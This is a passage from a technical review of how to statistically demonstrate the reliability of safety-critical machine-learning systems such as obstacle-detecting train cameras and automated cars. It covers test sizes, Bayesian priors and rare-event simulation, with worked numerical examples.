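They also found diminishing returns from debugging. After a command and control system had failed 40 times in testing, the total test time was 22 times its average time to failure at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average at that point. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones are rare and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can also introduce a new fault. Testers therefore have to restart the count of error-free tests after retraining a neural network.

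The extreme targets have a reasonable basis. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. According to Daniels and Tudor, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4, but another part of the standard describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

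The lowest error rate that testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can pay for. Other writers have since attributed a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ to Littlewood and Strigini, who reply in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they never proposed one.

It depends particularly on how often the system receives an input that matters. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month, with each input taking a tenth of a second to test, would need only 16 days of testing to meet the aircraft target. They set such cases aside because real-time systems rarely receive inputs so infrequently, but the obstacle detector on the freight train does. It meets two obstacles a day, so a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows it to miss a fraction of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of them, and the rule of three requires a test on 2.5 million obstacles without a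 miss. At a tenth of a second per picture, a computer could run this test in three days, but the railway does not have 2.5 million independent, correctly labelled pictures of obstacles.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that automated cars would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale, because the fleets of the time would have taken tens or hundreds of years to drive the required miles.

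The distance is much shorter for less serious harm. According to RAND, the research organisation that published the study, the US had 78 injuries per 100 million miles in 2015, about 70 times the number of deaths. The rule of three therefore requires just under 4 million miles without an injury. Even a good car may injure someone over that distance, for instance when another driver hits it, so a real test would need to be longer and allow for some injuries.

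### Why a clean test can mislead

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, the labels are right, the inputs follow the operational profile and nobody used the test results to choose the model.

Because successive video frames are alike, a test can contain far less evidence than its frame count suggests. Suppose a railway tests its camera on 3,000 frames and finds no misses, but the frames show only 100 obstacles, with 30 frames of each. If the correlation between errors on frames of the same obstacle is ρ, the 3,000 frames are worth roughly this many independent ones:

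3,000 / (1 + 29ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, the frames are equivalent to 111 independent ones, so the upper bound on the miss rate is 2.7% instead of 0.1%. Testers seldom know ρ, so it is safer to count each obstacle as one trial. A hundred obstacles without a miss give an upper bound of 3%.

Labelling mistakes are most harmful when the model makes the same mistakes as the annotators. Suppose 3,000 pictures each contain an obstacle, and the annotators overlook 1% of the obstacles, such as people in dark clothing at dusk. The model finds all 2,970 labelled obstacles but misses half of the 30 unlabelled ones. The test records no misses and gives an upper bound of 0.1%, while the true miss rate is 0.5%. The opposite mistake, where an annotator labels a shadow as an obstacle and the model rightly ignores it, is easier to correct, because engineers examine every recorded miss but rarely examine the recorded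 successes.

Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, which made doubts about the "test oracle", the means of deciding whether an answer is right, more important. If one label in a thousand is wrong, the test cannot support a claim of one miss in a hundred thousand. A railway could place objects on a test track and record their positions, so that the labels do not depend on anyone seeing the objects in the pictures.

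When the test pictures do not follow the operational profile, testers can reweight the results. In the table above, replacing the test shares with the service shares raises the estimate from 0.37% to the correct 0.91%. But in a test of 3,000 pictures, only 60 would show fog. If the camera missed 6 of these, its miss rate in fog could plausibly be from 4% to 20%, so fog alone would contribute between 0.2 and 1 percentage points to the total. The railway would do better to collect many more fog pictures than would match fog's share of service, and then reweight.

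Reweighting works only for conditions that someone has listed. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) describes many other ways a dataset can differ from reality. For example, people pose when they know they are being photographed. A railway that films its own staff standing on the track may therefore learn little about how well its camera detects trespassers.

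Reusing a test set also makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a team tests twenty versions on the same 2,995 pictures and keeps one that makes no mistakes. If every version has an error probability of 10⁻³ and they err independently, each has a 5% chance of making no mistakes, and the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Testing on about 6,000 pictures would reduce this to 5%. Enlarging the test set in this way no longer works once developers have studied the mistakes and retrained the model to avoid them, so they then need new pictures.

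Goldman and Tsotsos cite a case in which researchers used the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two widely used image collections. Existing classifiers did much worse on the new sets. Goldman and Tsotsos suggest that models learn shortcuts that work only on biased data. Reuse of the old test sets, or new pictures that happen to be harder, could also produce a similar drop.

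### Whether an image dataset can be large enough

Goldman and Tsotsos go further and argue that in most domains no image dataset will ever be large enough to test a model. Their argument uses a formula from survey statistics for the expected squared error of a measured accuracy:

squared error = ρ² × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

N is the number of images the model could be given, n is the number in the test set, and σ² is at most 1/4. ρ is the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the model gets it right. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, but most image datasets are not random samples, because their makers choose some categories and then fill them with images from search engines or their own photographs.

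Suppose the test set contains half of all possible images and ρ is 0.1, which social scientists would consider small. The squared error is then 0.01 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0025, and its square root is 5 percentage points. A random sample of 100 images would have the same typical error. If there are 10²⁰ possible images, a dataset with this ρ would need 5 × 10¹⁹ of them to measure accuracy to within 5 points.

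The requirement to test half of all images assumes that ρ stays at 0.1, which is impossible for a small test set. Under a limit that Goldman and Tsotsos themselves give, a billion images out of 10²⁰ can have a correlation of at most about 3 × 10⁻⁶. At that value the formula allows any error, but at a tenth of it, the error is again 5 points with only a billion images. The formula therefore shows that the error depends on how the images were chosen, not that a dataset has to be impossibly large. It also shows that nobody can work out ρ from the dataset alone. In the railway example, a million pictures with the wrong share of fog would give the same 0.37% as 3,000 do.

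An organization can sometimes treat the data it collects as a random sample. A hospital can do this with every X-ray it takes in a year, provided that its X-rays change little from year to year. A railway can similarly record everything its cameras film on a line. The recording represents that line well, but obstacles are rare. If the line has one obstacle a month, a year of recording contains only twelve, and even if the camera detects them all, the railway can claim only that the miss rate is below 22%.

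Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead of measuring its accuracy. Such an examination could reveal that a classifier relies on snow to identify bears, but it doesn't produce a probability that can be used in a fault tree.

### Adding up errors cell by cell

Dong and colleagues try to learn more from the same data by splitting the integral for λ into many small pieces and estimating each piece separately. They demonstrate the method on a challenge set by the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, in which a model sorts points on a square into two classes and the assessor has to give an upper bound on the model's error probability. The points could stand for red and green signals.

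1. They divide the square into cells so small that all points in a cell should belong to the same class. The closest two points of different classes are 0.004013 apart, so they make each cell 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. They estimate how often an input will fall in each cell. To do this they place a smooth bump of probability on every data point, add up the bumps, and multiply the height at the centre of the cell by the cell's area. This assumes that the data follow the operational profile, which training data often do not, because developers tend to collect similar numbers from each class.
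3. They estimate the share of errors in each cell by testing the model on random points there. The correct answer is the label of the data points in the cell. If a cell contains data points from both classes, they count the model as wrong throughout. If it contains none, they take the model's own majority answer as correct.
4. They multiply each cell's share of errors by its probability and add up the results. The uncertainties of the cells give a variance for the total, and adding 1.96 standard deviations gives an upper bound with 97.5% confidence.

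The table shows the results for the Siemens data and two other artificial datasets.

| Dataset | Measured test error | Estimated error probability | Published upper bound | Bound recalculated from the published variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% | 0.9% |
| Sparse | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% | 1.6% |
| Dense | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% | 0.8% |

The last two columns differ because the published bounds add 1.96 times the listed variance, whereas the formula adds 1.96 times its square root. Either the listed variances are mislabeled standard deviations, or the published bounds are too low.

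On the Siemens and sparse data, even the higher bound is far below the error rate that Dong and colleagues measured on test data. They attribute this to the models' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. But if the test points follow the operational profile, the test error is a direct estimate of λ, and an upper bound should not be a half or a fifth of it. Step 3 probably causes much of the gap. When a model gets an entire empty cell wrong, its majority answer is wrong too, so the method records no errors there. Dong and colleagues concede that this step makes a strong assumption if the model has regions where it does worse than guessing.

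The difference between the published bound and the test result could decide whether a classifier is approved. In the underwater-robot example, the classifier was allowed to fail on 0.5% of objects. A classifier with the Siemens figures would meet this limit according to the published bound, but according to the test it would fail more than three times as often as allowed.

The method also becomes impractical when the input has many dimensions, because there are too many cells to count. With 250 divisions per dimension, three dimensions give 15.6 million cells and ten give about 10²⁴. A picture from the robot's camera consists of 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second neural network to compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers and estimate the operational profile from these. They then test the model on slightly altered versions of a random selection of pictures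 and take a weighted average of the results. The number of cells no longer matters, but the estimate covers only inputs close to the pictures already collected, so it leaves out snow, for example, if none of them show it.

The results on images also depend on which alterations count as realistic. Dong and colleagues compared ordinary models with models trained on deliberately disturbed images. On CIFAR-10, this training raised the test error from 8.5% to 16.3%, yet the estimated error probability was lower for the retrained model. The method assumes that all small changes to the pixels around each image are equally likely, whereas rain on a lens or a low sun changes an image in more specific ways. If these are the changes that occur in service, the ordinary model, which has the lower test error, may well be safer. For a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, the same kind of training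 reduced the average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that a loss of this size can make the model less reliable overall.

### Checking every input

Engineers do not need to estimate an error rate if they can list every possible input and know the right answer to each. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) does this for two small systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Designers of such systems calculate the best advice for every situation in advance and store it in a table. For the next generation of collision-avoidance equipment, the raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Neural networks can store nearly the same information in much less space, but they get some entries wrong.

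Christensen and colleagues trained 40 small networks for turning left or right, each covering 53,792 situations, and nine for climbing or descending, each covering 4,053,465. They compared every network answer with the original table. On average, the turning networks matched the table in 99.65% of situations and the climbing and descending networks in 97.77%. They stored the correct answers for the remaining situations in a lookup table, the "safety net", which the system checks before it runs the network.

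On the listed situations, the combined system has an error probability of exactly zero, whatever the operational profile. At the speeds Christensen and colleagues measured on a workstation, running through all the situations takes less than a minute for turns and about half an hour for climbs and descents. They used the same data for training and testing, which does no harm here because there are no unseen situations, though it would normally make a test worthless. The complete systems occupy 4.8 and 223 megabytes, so both would fit on the flight computer.

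The guarantee covers only the listed situations. The turning system lists 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, about one every 9 degrees, and rounds anything in between to the nearest listed situation. The original tables interpolated instead, so the system and the tables can give different advice between the listed points. An earlier safety net by other researchers had a proof covering whole regions rather than single points, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. The check also establishes only that the system agrees with the table, so the system repeats any bad advice the table gives.

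Both systems are simplified versions of the real equipment. The turning system, for instance, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full version would have about 1.2 billion situations, compared with 53,792 for each of their turning networks. A computer could still work through all of them, although the lookup table would be much larger.

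A railway could use the same approach for a small network that chooses how hard to brake from the train's speed, the gradient and the distance to an obstacle, but not for the camera-based system that detects the obstacle. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰, and there is no table of correct answers to check the system's outputs against.

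## Combining test results with earlier evidence

If a railway's camera detects 100 out of 100 obstacles in a test, the railway can claim from that test only that the miss rate is below 3%. It usually has other evidence too. The same camera may have worked for years on another line, or engineers may have paired it with a simpler sensor that they could verify thoroughly. Bayesian inference combines such evidence with the test results. Before the test, the assessor describes how plausible each failure probability is, using a distribution called the *prior*. The assessor then uses the test results to calculate an updated distribution, called the *posterior*.

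### Updating a failure probability

The usual prior for a failure probability x is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹. Its mean is a/(a + b). If the system fails k times in n independent trials, the posterior is also a Beta distribution:

Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

With a = b = 1, the prior is uniform, so every failure probability x from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After 100 detected obstacles and no misses, the posterior is Beta(1, 101). Its mean is 1/102, or about 0.98%, and x is below 2.9% with 95% probability, close to the 3% bound from the rule of three.

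The table compares this prior with two others. The Jeffreys prior is a common default that gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. Beta(1, 999) could describe the beliefs of an assessor with long experience of similar cameras.

| Prior | Mean after 0 misses in 100 | 95% upper bound after 0 misses in 100 | Mean after 100 misses in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.98% | 2.9% | 1.01% |
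| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 0.50% | 1.9% | 1.00% |
| Experienced, Beta(1, 999) | 0.09% | 0.27% | 0.92% |

The three assessors' estimates nearly agree after 100 misses but differ by a factor of eleven after none, and safety tests usually end with few or no failures. The experienced assessor's upper bound was already 0.30% before the test, so the 100 obstacles barely changed it. This assessor's prior is equivalent to starting from the uniform prior and seeing 998 obstacles without a miss, and few assessors could produce evidence to justify it.

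### Stating only what can be defended

A Beta distribution assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates, which requires more knowledge than assessors have. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead makes a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴". Infinitely many priors are consistent with this statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed the idea for an expert who makes a single claim about a program.

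An assessor who specifies only part of a prior may need far more failure-free tests than one who specifies all of it. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider a program that should have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. Under a uniform prior, the program must first handle 4,602 demands without a failure. When they kept only two facts about that prior, a probability of 10⁻⁶ that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁶ and a probability of 10⁻⁴ that it is below 10⁻⁴, the required number rose to 46,861. With other cut-off points and longer periods of future operation, it ranged from about 39,000 to 52,000, while the uniform prior always required 4,602.

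The least favourable prior in the first case puts nearly all its weight on a failure probability of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. A program with that failure probability would often pass a test of 4,602 demands, but it would fail in about one of every 90 runs of 46 demands. The uniform prior spreads the same weight over failure probabilities up to 1, so most of it falls on programs so unreliable that a short test would expose them.

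### The miles an automated car must drive

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to the question that Kalra and Paddock had asked about automated cars. Let X be the unknown probability of a death per mile. Before the road test, the assessor states two beliefs:

- With confidence θ, X is no higher than an engineering target ε.
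- X is certainly no lower than some tiny value, such as 10⁻¹⁵, because a tyre can always burst.

Their first theorem shows that the least favourable prior then has only two possible values of X. If the car drives n miles without a death and the assessor wants to claim that X is at most p, where p is higher than ε, the prior puts probability θ on ε and 1 − θ just above p. The good car is then as bad as the stated belief allows, and the bad car only just fails the claim, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. The confidence in the claim after the test is at least:

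c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Solving for the number of miles gives:

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

American drivers caused 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, and p is set to this rate. Zhao and colleagues set ε to one hundredth of p. For θ = 0.9 and c = 0.95, the logarithm is ln 2.11 = 0.747, and dividing it by p − ε = 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ gives 69 million miles.

| Confidence before the test that the car meets the target | Miles without a death |
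|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |
| Frequentist test, which uses no prior | 275 million |

The conservative method therefore requires less driving than the frequentist test only if the assessor starts with at least about 50% confidence that the car meets the target. The frequentist test only limits the chance that a car worse than human drivers would pass, whereas the Bayesian calculation gives a 95% probability that this car is at least as safe as human drivers, provided that the stated beliefs are sound.

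The railway can feasibly run enough tests on its camera. If it is 90% confident before testing that the camera misses at most one obstacle in 10,000, and wants 95% confidence that the camera misses at most one in 1,000, the camera must detect 830 obstacles without a miss, instead of the 2,995 required by testing alone. If the railway's initial confidence is only 10%, the camera must detect about 5,700 without a miss.

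No amount of testing can support a claim of a rate below ε, because the assessor has stated nothing about lower values. A single death also greatly increases the number of miles needed. To claim a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ with θ = 0.9, a car needs about 186 million miles without a death, but Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs 3.88 billion with one. After a death, the least favourable prior is one in which a good car has a death rate of 10⁻¹⁵. A death would be almost impossible at that rate, so the one that occurred is strong evidence that the car is bad. With a uniform prior, the car needs only 1.15 billion miles.

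Assessors can't reuse the least favourable prior from one calculation in another, because the prior that minimises confidence in a bound differs from the one that maximises the expected death rate. Zhao and colleagues show that swapping them gives results that are too optimistic.

### After a change of model or surroundings

A developer who retrains a model every few weeks will never accumulate 69 million miles on one version. IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) considers the objection that this rule is too strict because small changes seldom make a system much less reliable. In its method, the assessor states a confidence φ that the new situation is no worse than the old one.

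Different changes justify different values of φ. If a railway adds an independent sensor that can stop the train but can't prevent the camera from doing so, the new system should miss only obstacles that the old one also missed, and φ can be close to 1. If programmers fix a known fault, φ depends on how often fixes in similar projects have made things worse. Retraining is harder to judge because it can change a model's answers everywhere, as it did in the attack-detection network that Bloomfield and colleagues retrained. A developer whose last 20 updates included one that raised the failure rate would have trouble defending a φ above 0.95.

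A second theorem by Zhao and colleagues quantifies the effect of such doubts. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor was 90% confident beforehand that it met the target.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the new version would need if the assessor ignored the old one. This is partly because the single-version calculation assumes 90% confidence in the new version, whereas here the 90% applies only to the old one. But even if the assessor has 90% confidence in both, Salako and colleagues' formula gives about 81 million miles.

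The rest of the explanation is that the stated beliefs allow the new version to be inadequate whenever the old one is superb. A very long record without deaths suggests that the old version is superb, so beyond some point extra miles on the old version increase the number of miles required of the new one. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody believes the two versions are related in this way. They reply that nothing the assessor stated rules it out, and that an absurd prior is a reason to check whether the evidence supports a further statement of belief. They also warn against choosing the form of belief that gives the most convenient answer.

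*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses this approach to give partial weight to evidence from a previous operating domain. In its example, a car has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, which the paper takes as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no worse. It also assumes 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The claim is that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

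After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the reported confidence is 84.4% with no winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 winter scenarios that also had no failures. Those winter scenarios are estimated to replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence because it can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse.

The two percentages do not follow from the stated inputs. A prior that puts 80% on a summer failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and 20% just above 10⁻³ is consistent with every stated belief. After 200 summer scenarios, it gives a confidence of 82.7%, so the guaranteed minimum cannot be 84.4%. With the formula from Salako and colleagues, the winter scenarios raise the confidence from 82.7% to 84.7%, as much as about 160 more summer scenarios would. This equivalence is similar to the published one, but the confidence is lower.

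A count of difficult scenarios is also not enough to support the 90% figure. A car that handles rain well but fails to detect pedestrians among summer foliage could perform worse in summer, even though summer has fewer difficult conditions.

### Incomplete and inaccurate records

The usefulness of earlier evidence depends on how well it was recorded. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that are correct but lack detail. In their example, a monitor in an automated car allows or stops each planned manoeuvre. It can fail by stopping a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one, but the log may record only that it failed. The assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails in at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its decisions and wants 95% confidence in a somewhat higher bound.

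If the monitor never fails, the missing detail makes no difference. But suppose it fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, which would take a thousand cars nearly three years, with each making ten decisions a second. The table shows how many further decisions without a failure would then restore the assessor's confidence.

| What the assessor knows | Further decisions needed |
|---|---|
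| A failure occurred, type unknown | about 10¹⁰ |
| The type, and that even a good monitor makes each type of error at a rate of at least 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10¹³ |
| The type, but no minimum rate for each type | no number is enough |

The less detailed log, which records only "failure", leads to the more optimistic conclusion. A sceptic may suppose that a good monitor makes almost no errors except unnecessary stops. One dangerous manoeuvre that it allowed is then strong evidence that the monitor is bad, but this log doesn't show which type of failure occurred. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two unnecessary stops, two dangerous manoeuvres, or one of each.

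Their analysis does not account for errors in the records. When a monitor stops a manoeuvre, nobody can observe whether the manoeuvre would have been dangerous, so engineers have to reconstruct the outcome by simulation, and the label is often uncertain. In the railway example, the staff may not notice every miss. If they record no misses in 10,000 obstacles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the miss rate. If they notice only half of the misses, the correct bound is 0.06%, and if they notice one in ten, it is 0.3%. The railway can measure the share of misses the staff notice by placing test objects on the line without telling them.

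Salako and Muhammad also examined cases where the assessor doubts that successive decisions are independent. With any such doubt, a lengthening run without failures first raises the guaranteed confidence but eventually lowers it towards zero, because a very long run may only mean that conditions stayed easy. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that a few failures can let confidence keep growing, perhaps because they show that the test included difficult conditions.

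### Evidence for the prior confidence

The main objection to all these calculations is that the initial confidence needs its own evidence. In the automated car example, 69 million miles of test driving only about double the odds that the car is safe enough, from 9:1 to 19:1. The initial odds come from the assumption that the car is probably a hundred times safer than human drivers, which someone has to justify before the test.

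Confident assessments made before operation have been badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. An earlier paper by the same researchers notes that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can reliably put an absolute probability on a safety argument.

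Conservative Bayesian inference starts from some confidence that the system has no faults, and this confidence can come from a structured review. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed one such method, *Assurance 2.0*, in which assessors record each doubt about a safety argument and how they dealt with it. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the resulting confidence against history by asking what share of similar systems that passed the same verification later proved free of safety faults. They expect strong confidence mainly where a simple conventional safety system backs up the learned one, because engineers can verify the simple system by established methods. For a camera without such a backup, there is little history to check against.

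A second reply, in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), is that moderate confidence is enough for a limited period of operation, which then provides more evidence. The assessor states only the probability that the system has no dangerous faults. The table shows how much more the system can operate with a 95% chance of having no accidents.

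| Prior probability of no dangerous faults | Further operation, as a multiple of past operation without accidents |
|---|---|
| 7% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 92% | 5 |

At 50%, ten months without an accident therefore justify two more. The multiples apply to total operation, so a growing fleet reaches the limit sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, a multiple of 5 becomes √6 − 1 ≈ 1.45 in calendar time, and one year without an accident justifies about 17 more months.

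This reply works best for simple vehicles in closed surroundings, such as trucks in a mine. A learned camera almost certainly has some faults, so Bishop and colleagues also let developers claim a very low accident rate instead of zero. For example, if a developer is 80% confident that its cars have at most one accident in 10⁸ km and wants a 90% chance of no accident, it can plan three times as much driving as it has completed without one. If one test car drives 10,000 km in a month without an accident, three cars can drive for the next month. This threefold rule is approximately right for about the first 100 car-months, after which the developer needs better evidence about the rate.

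The approach can't justify the first kilometre, because any multiple of zero kilometres is zero, so a car has to start on a closed track or with a safety driver. A single accident removes all the accumulated confidence, and so does an update, unless the developer can show that the new version is no worse.

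## Estimating rare failures by simulation and directed search

A simulator lets engineers look for accidents before a car or train is driven in the real world. In each run, the simulator draws a situation at random from a model of traffic, weather and human behaviour, and the driving software under test has to handle it. The share of runs that end in an accident is an estimate of the accident probability. With a good system, nearly every run ends without an accident, so engineers have developed methods that focus the runs on dangerous situations.

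### The cost of plain simulation

If the accident probability per run is p and engineers make N independent runs, the relative standard error of their estimate is:

√((1 − p) / (N × p))

If the probability of an accident is p = 10⁻⁵ per run, 100,000 runs produce one accident on average, and the standard error is as large as the estimate. Reducing the error to 10% of the estimate takes ten million runs. An accident ten times as rare takes 100 million runs to estimate with the same relative error.

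### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, engineers draw situations from a different distribution Q, called the proposal, in which dangerous situations are more common than in the original distribution P. They correct for this by giving each run x a weight:

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)
estimate of p = (sum of the weights of the runs that end in an accident) / N

Suppose a railway simulates encounters with obstacles. Dense fog occurs in 0.1% of them, and in fog the train hits one obstacle in five, so fog contributes 0.001 × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ to the collision probability. A thousand plain runs would include about one foggy run. The engineers instead put fog in half the runs and weight each foggy run by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 100 of the 500 foggy runs end in a collision, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁴, with a relative error of about 10%. Plain simulation would need about 555,000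 runs for the same precision.

Now suppose the engineers overlooked a low sun behind the obstacle, which also occurs in 0.1% of encounters and causes a collision in half of them. The true collision probability is then 7 × 10⁻⁴. But a low sun occurs on average in only 0.5 of the 1,000 runs, and there is a 78% chance that none of the 1,000 runs ends in a low-sun collision. The engineers would then report 2 × 10⁻⁴ give or take 10%, less than a third of the true value, and could not detect the mistake from their results. If one such collision does occur, its weight is about 2, a thousand times that of a foggy run, and the estimate jumps to about 2.2 × 10⁻³. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the study, but a single study will usually underestimate the probability.

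*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. The proposal must at least give some probability to every outcome possible under the original distribution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) meets this condition by mixing the original distribution into the proposal. The railway's proposal also meets it, since half its runs follow the ordinary weather, but still fails most of the time.

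Engineers can also have a program learn the proposal. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, simulated a car among five others on about 2 km of a Californian motorway, with the other drivers modelled on recorded traffic. Their cross-entropy method runs a batch of situations, picks out the most dangerous 1%, shifts the proposal towards them and repeats. Under the learned proposal, the other vehicles boxed the car in, and those behind it drove 20% faster. Dangerous runs became 2 to 20 times as frequent.

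The saving in runs was smaller than this suggests. For an event with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, the standard error after 100,000 runs fell from 14.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. Plain simulation would need 2.5 times as many runs to match that, but learning the proposal took another 500,000 runs. For a second car, which steered by camera, all four published estimates were lower than those from plain simulation, one of them by more than half. This may be due to chance, because the plain estimates are imprecise and the four share the same runs, but a missed failure region would also lower the estimates. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) warns that estimates from learned proposals can have unbounded error.

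### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches the accident through a series of near misses. It needs a margin m for each run, such as the distance between the stopped train and the obstacle, and a series of falling levels L₁, L₂ and so on down to zero, where the train hits the obstacle:

P(collision) = P(m < L₁) × P(m < L₂, given m < L₁) × …

Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest number of runs. The railway could proceed as follows:

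1. Run 1,000 random encounters and sort them by margin.
2. Keep the 100 with the smallest margins. The cut-off is L₁, and the first factor is 0.1.
3. Copy these until there are 1,000 again. Alter each copy at random, rejecting changes that lift the margin above L₁ and accepting the others by a rule that keeps common situations common.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero.

If this takes four rounds, the collision probability is 0.1⁴ = 10⁻⁴. If the runs were independent, 4,000 would give a relative error of 19%, and plain simulation would need about 280,000 to match it. The actual reduction in runs is smaller because the copies resemble one another and each needs several alterations. A probability of 10⁻⁸ would take only eight rounds, whereas plain simulation would need 10,000 times as many runs as it does for 10⁻⁴.

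Splitting can also miss a failure region if no near misses lead up to it. Fog shortens the distance at which the camera sees an obstacle, so the margin shrinks gradually as the fog thickens. A low sun might hide the obstacle completely within a narrow range of angles but leave the camera working normally just outside it. Encounters just outside that range would have comfortable margins, so the engineers would discard them in the first round. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) note in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the number of runs and the quality of the random alterations limit which kinds of failure the method discovers.

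Norden and colleagues used splitting to test OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system made by Comma AI, on simulated highways. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the runs that plain simulation would need. By then OpenPilot had driven more than 10 million real miles. At the estimated rate, it would have failed more than 8,000 times over that distance, yet they note the lack of publicly discussed incidents. Drivers supervise the system and may have corrected most of its failures, or the simulated traffic may have been harder than real traffic.

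Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already use similar techniques and that the main difficulty is the large number of variables in a driving situation. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with importance sampling and accurately estimates probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵ on test problems. The driverless freight train may miss only about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of obstacles, which is below this range.

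### Searches that only find failures

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks, which support different claims.

| Task | What an assessor can claim from the result |
|---|---|
| Find any failure (falsification) | The simulated system can fail in this way |
| Find the most likely failure | The simulated system can fail in this way, and the search found no likelier way |
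| Estimate the failure probability | The simulated system fails with about this probability, within a stated error |

Adaptive stress testing belongs in the second row. It trains a program to control disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of other cars, and rewards it for causing a crash with disturbances that are as likely as possible. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied it to a commercial self-driving truck system, along with a method that trains a generative model to produce failures. Both methods found failures where plain simulation had found none. A statistical analysis then identified the pattern of sensor noise that the failures had in common, which helps engineers work out what to fix.

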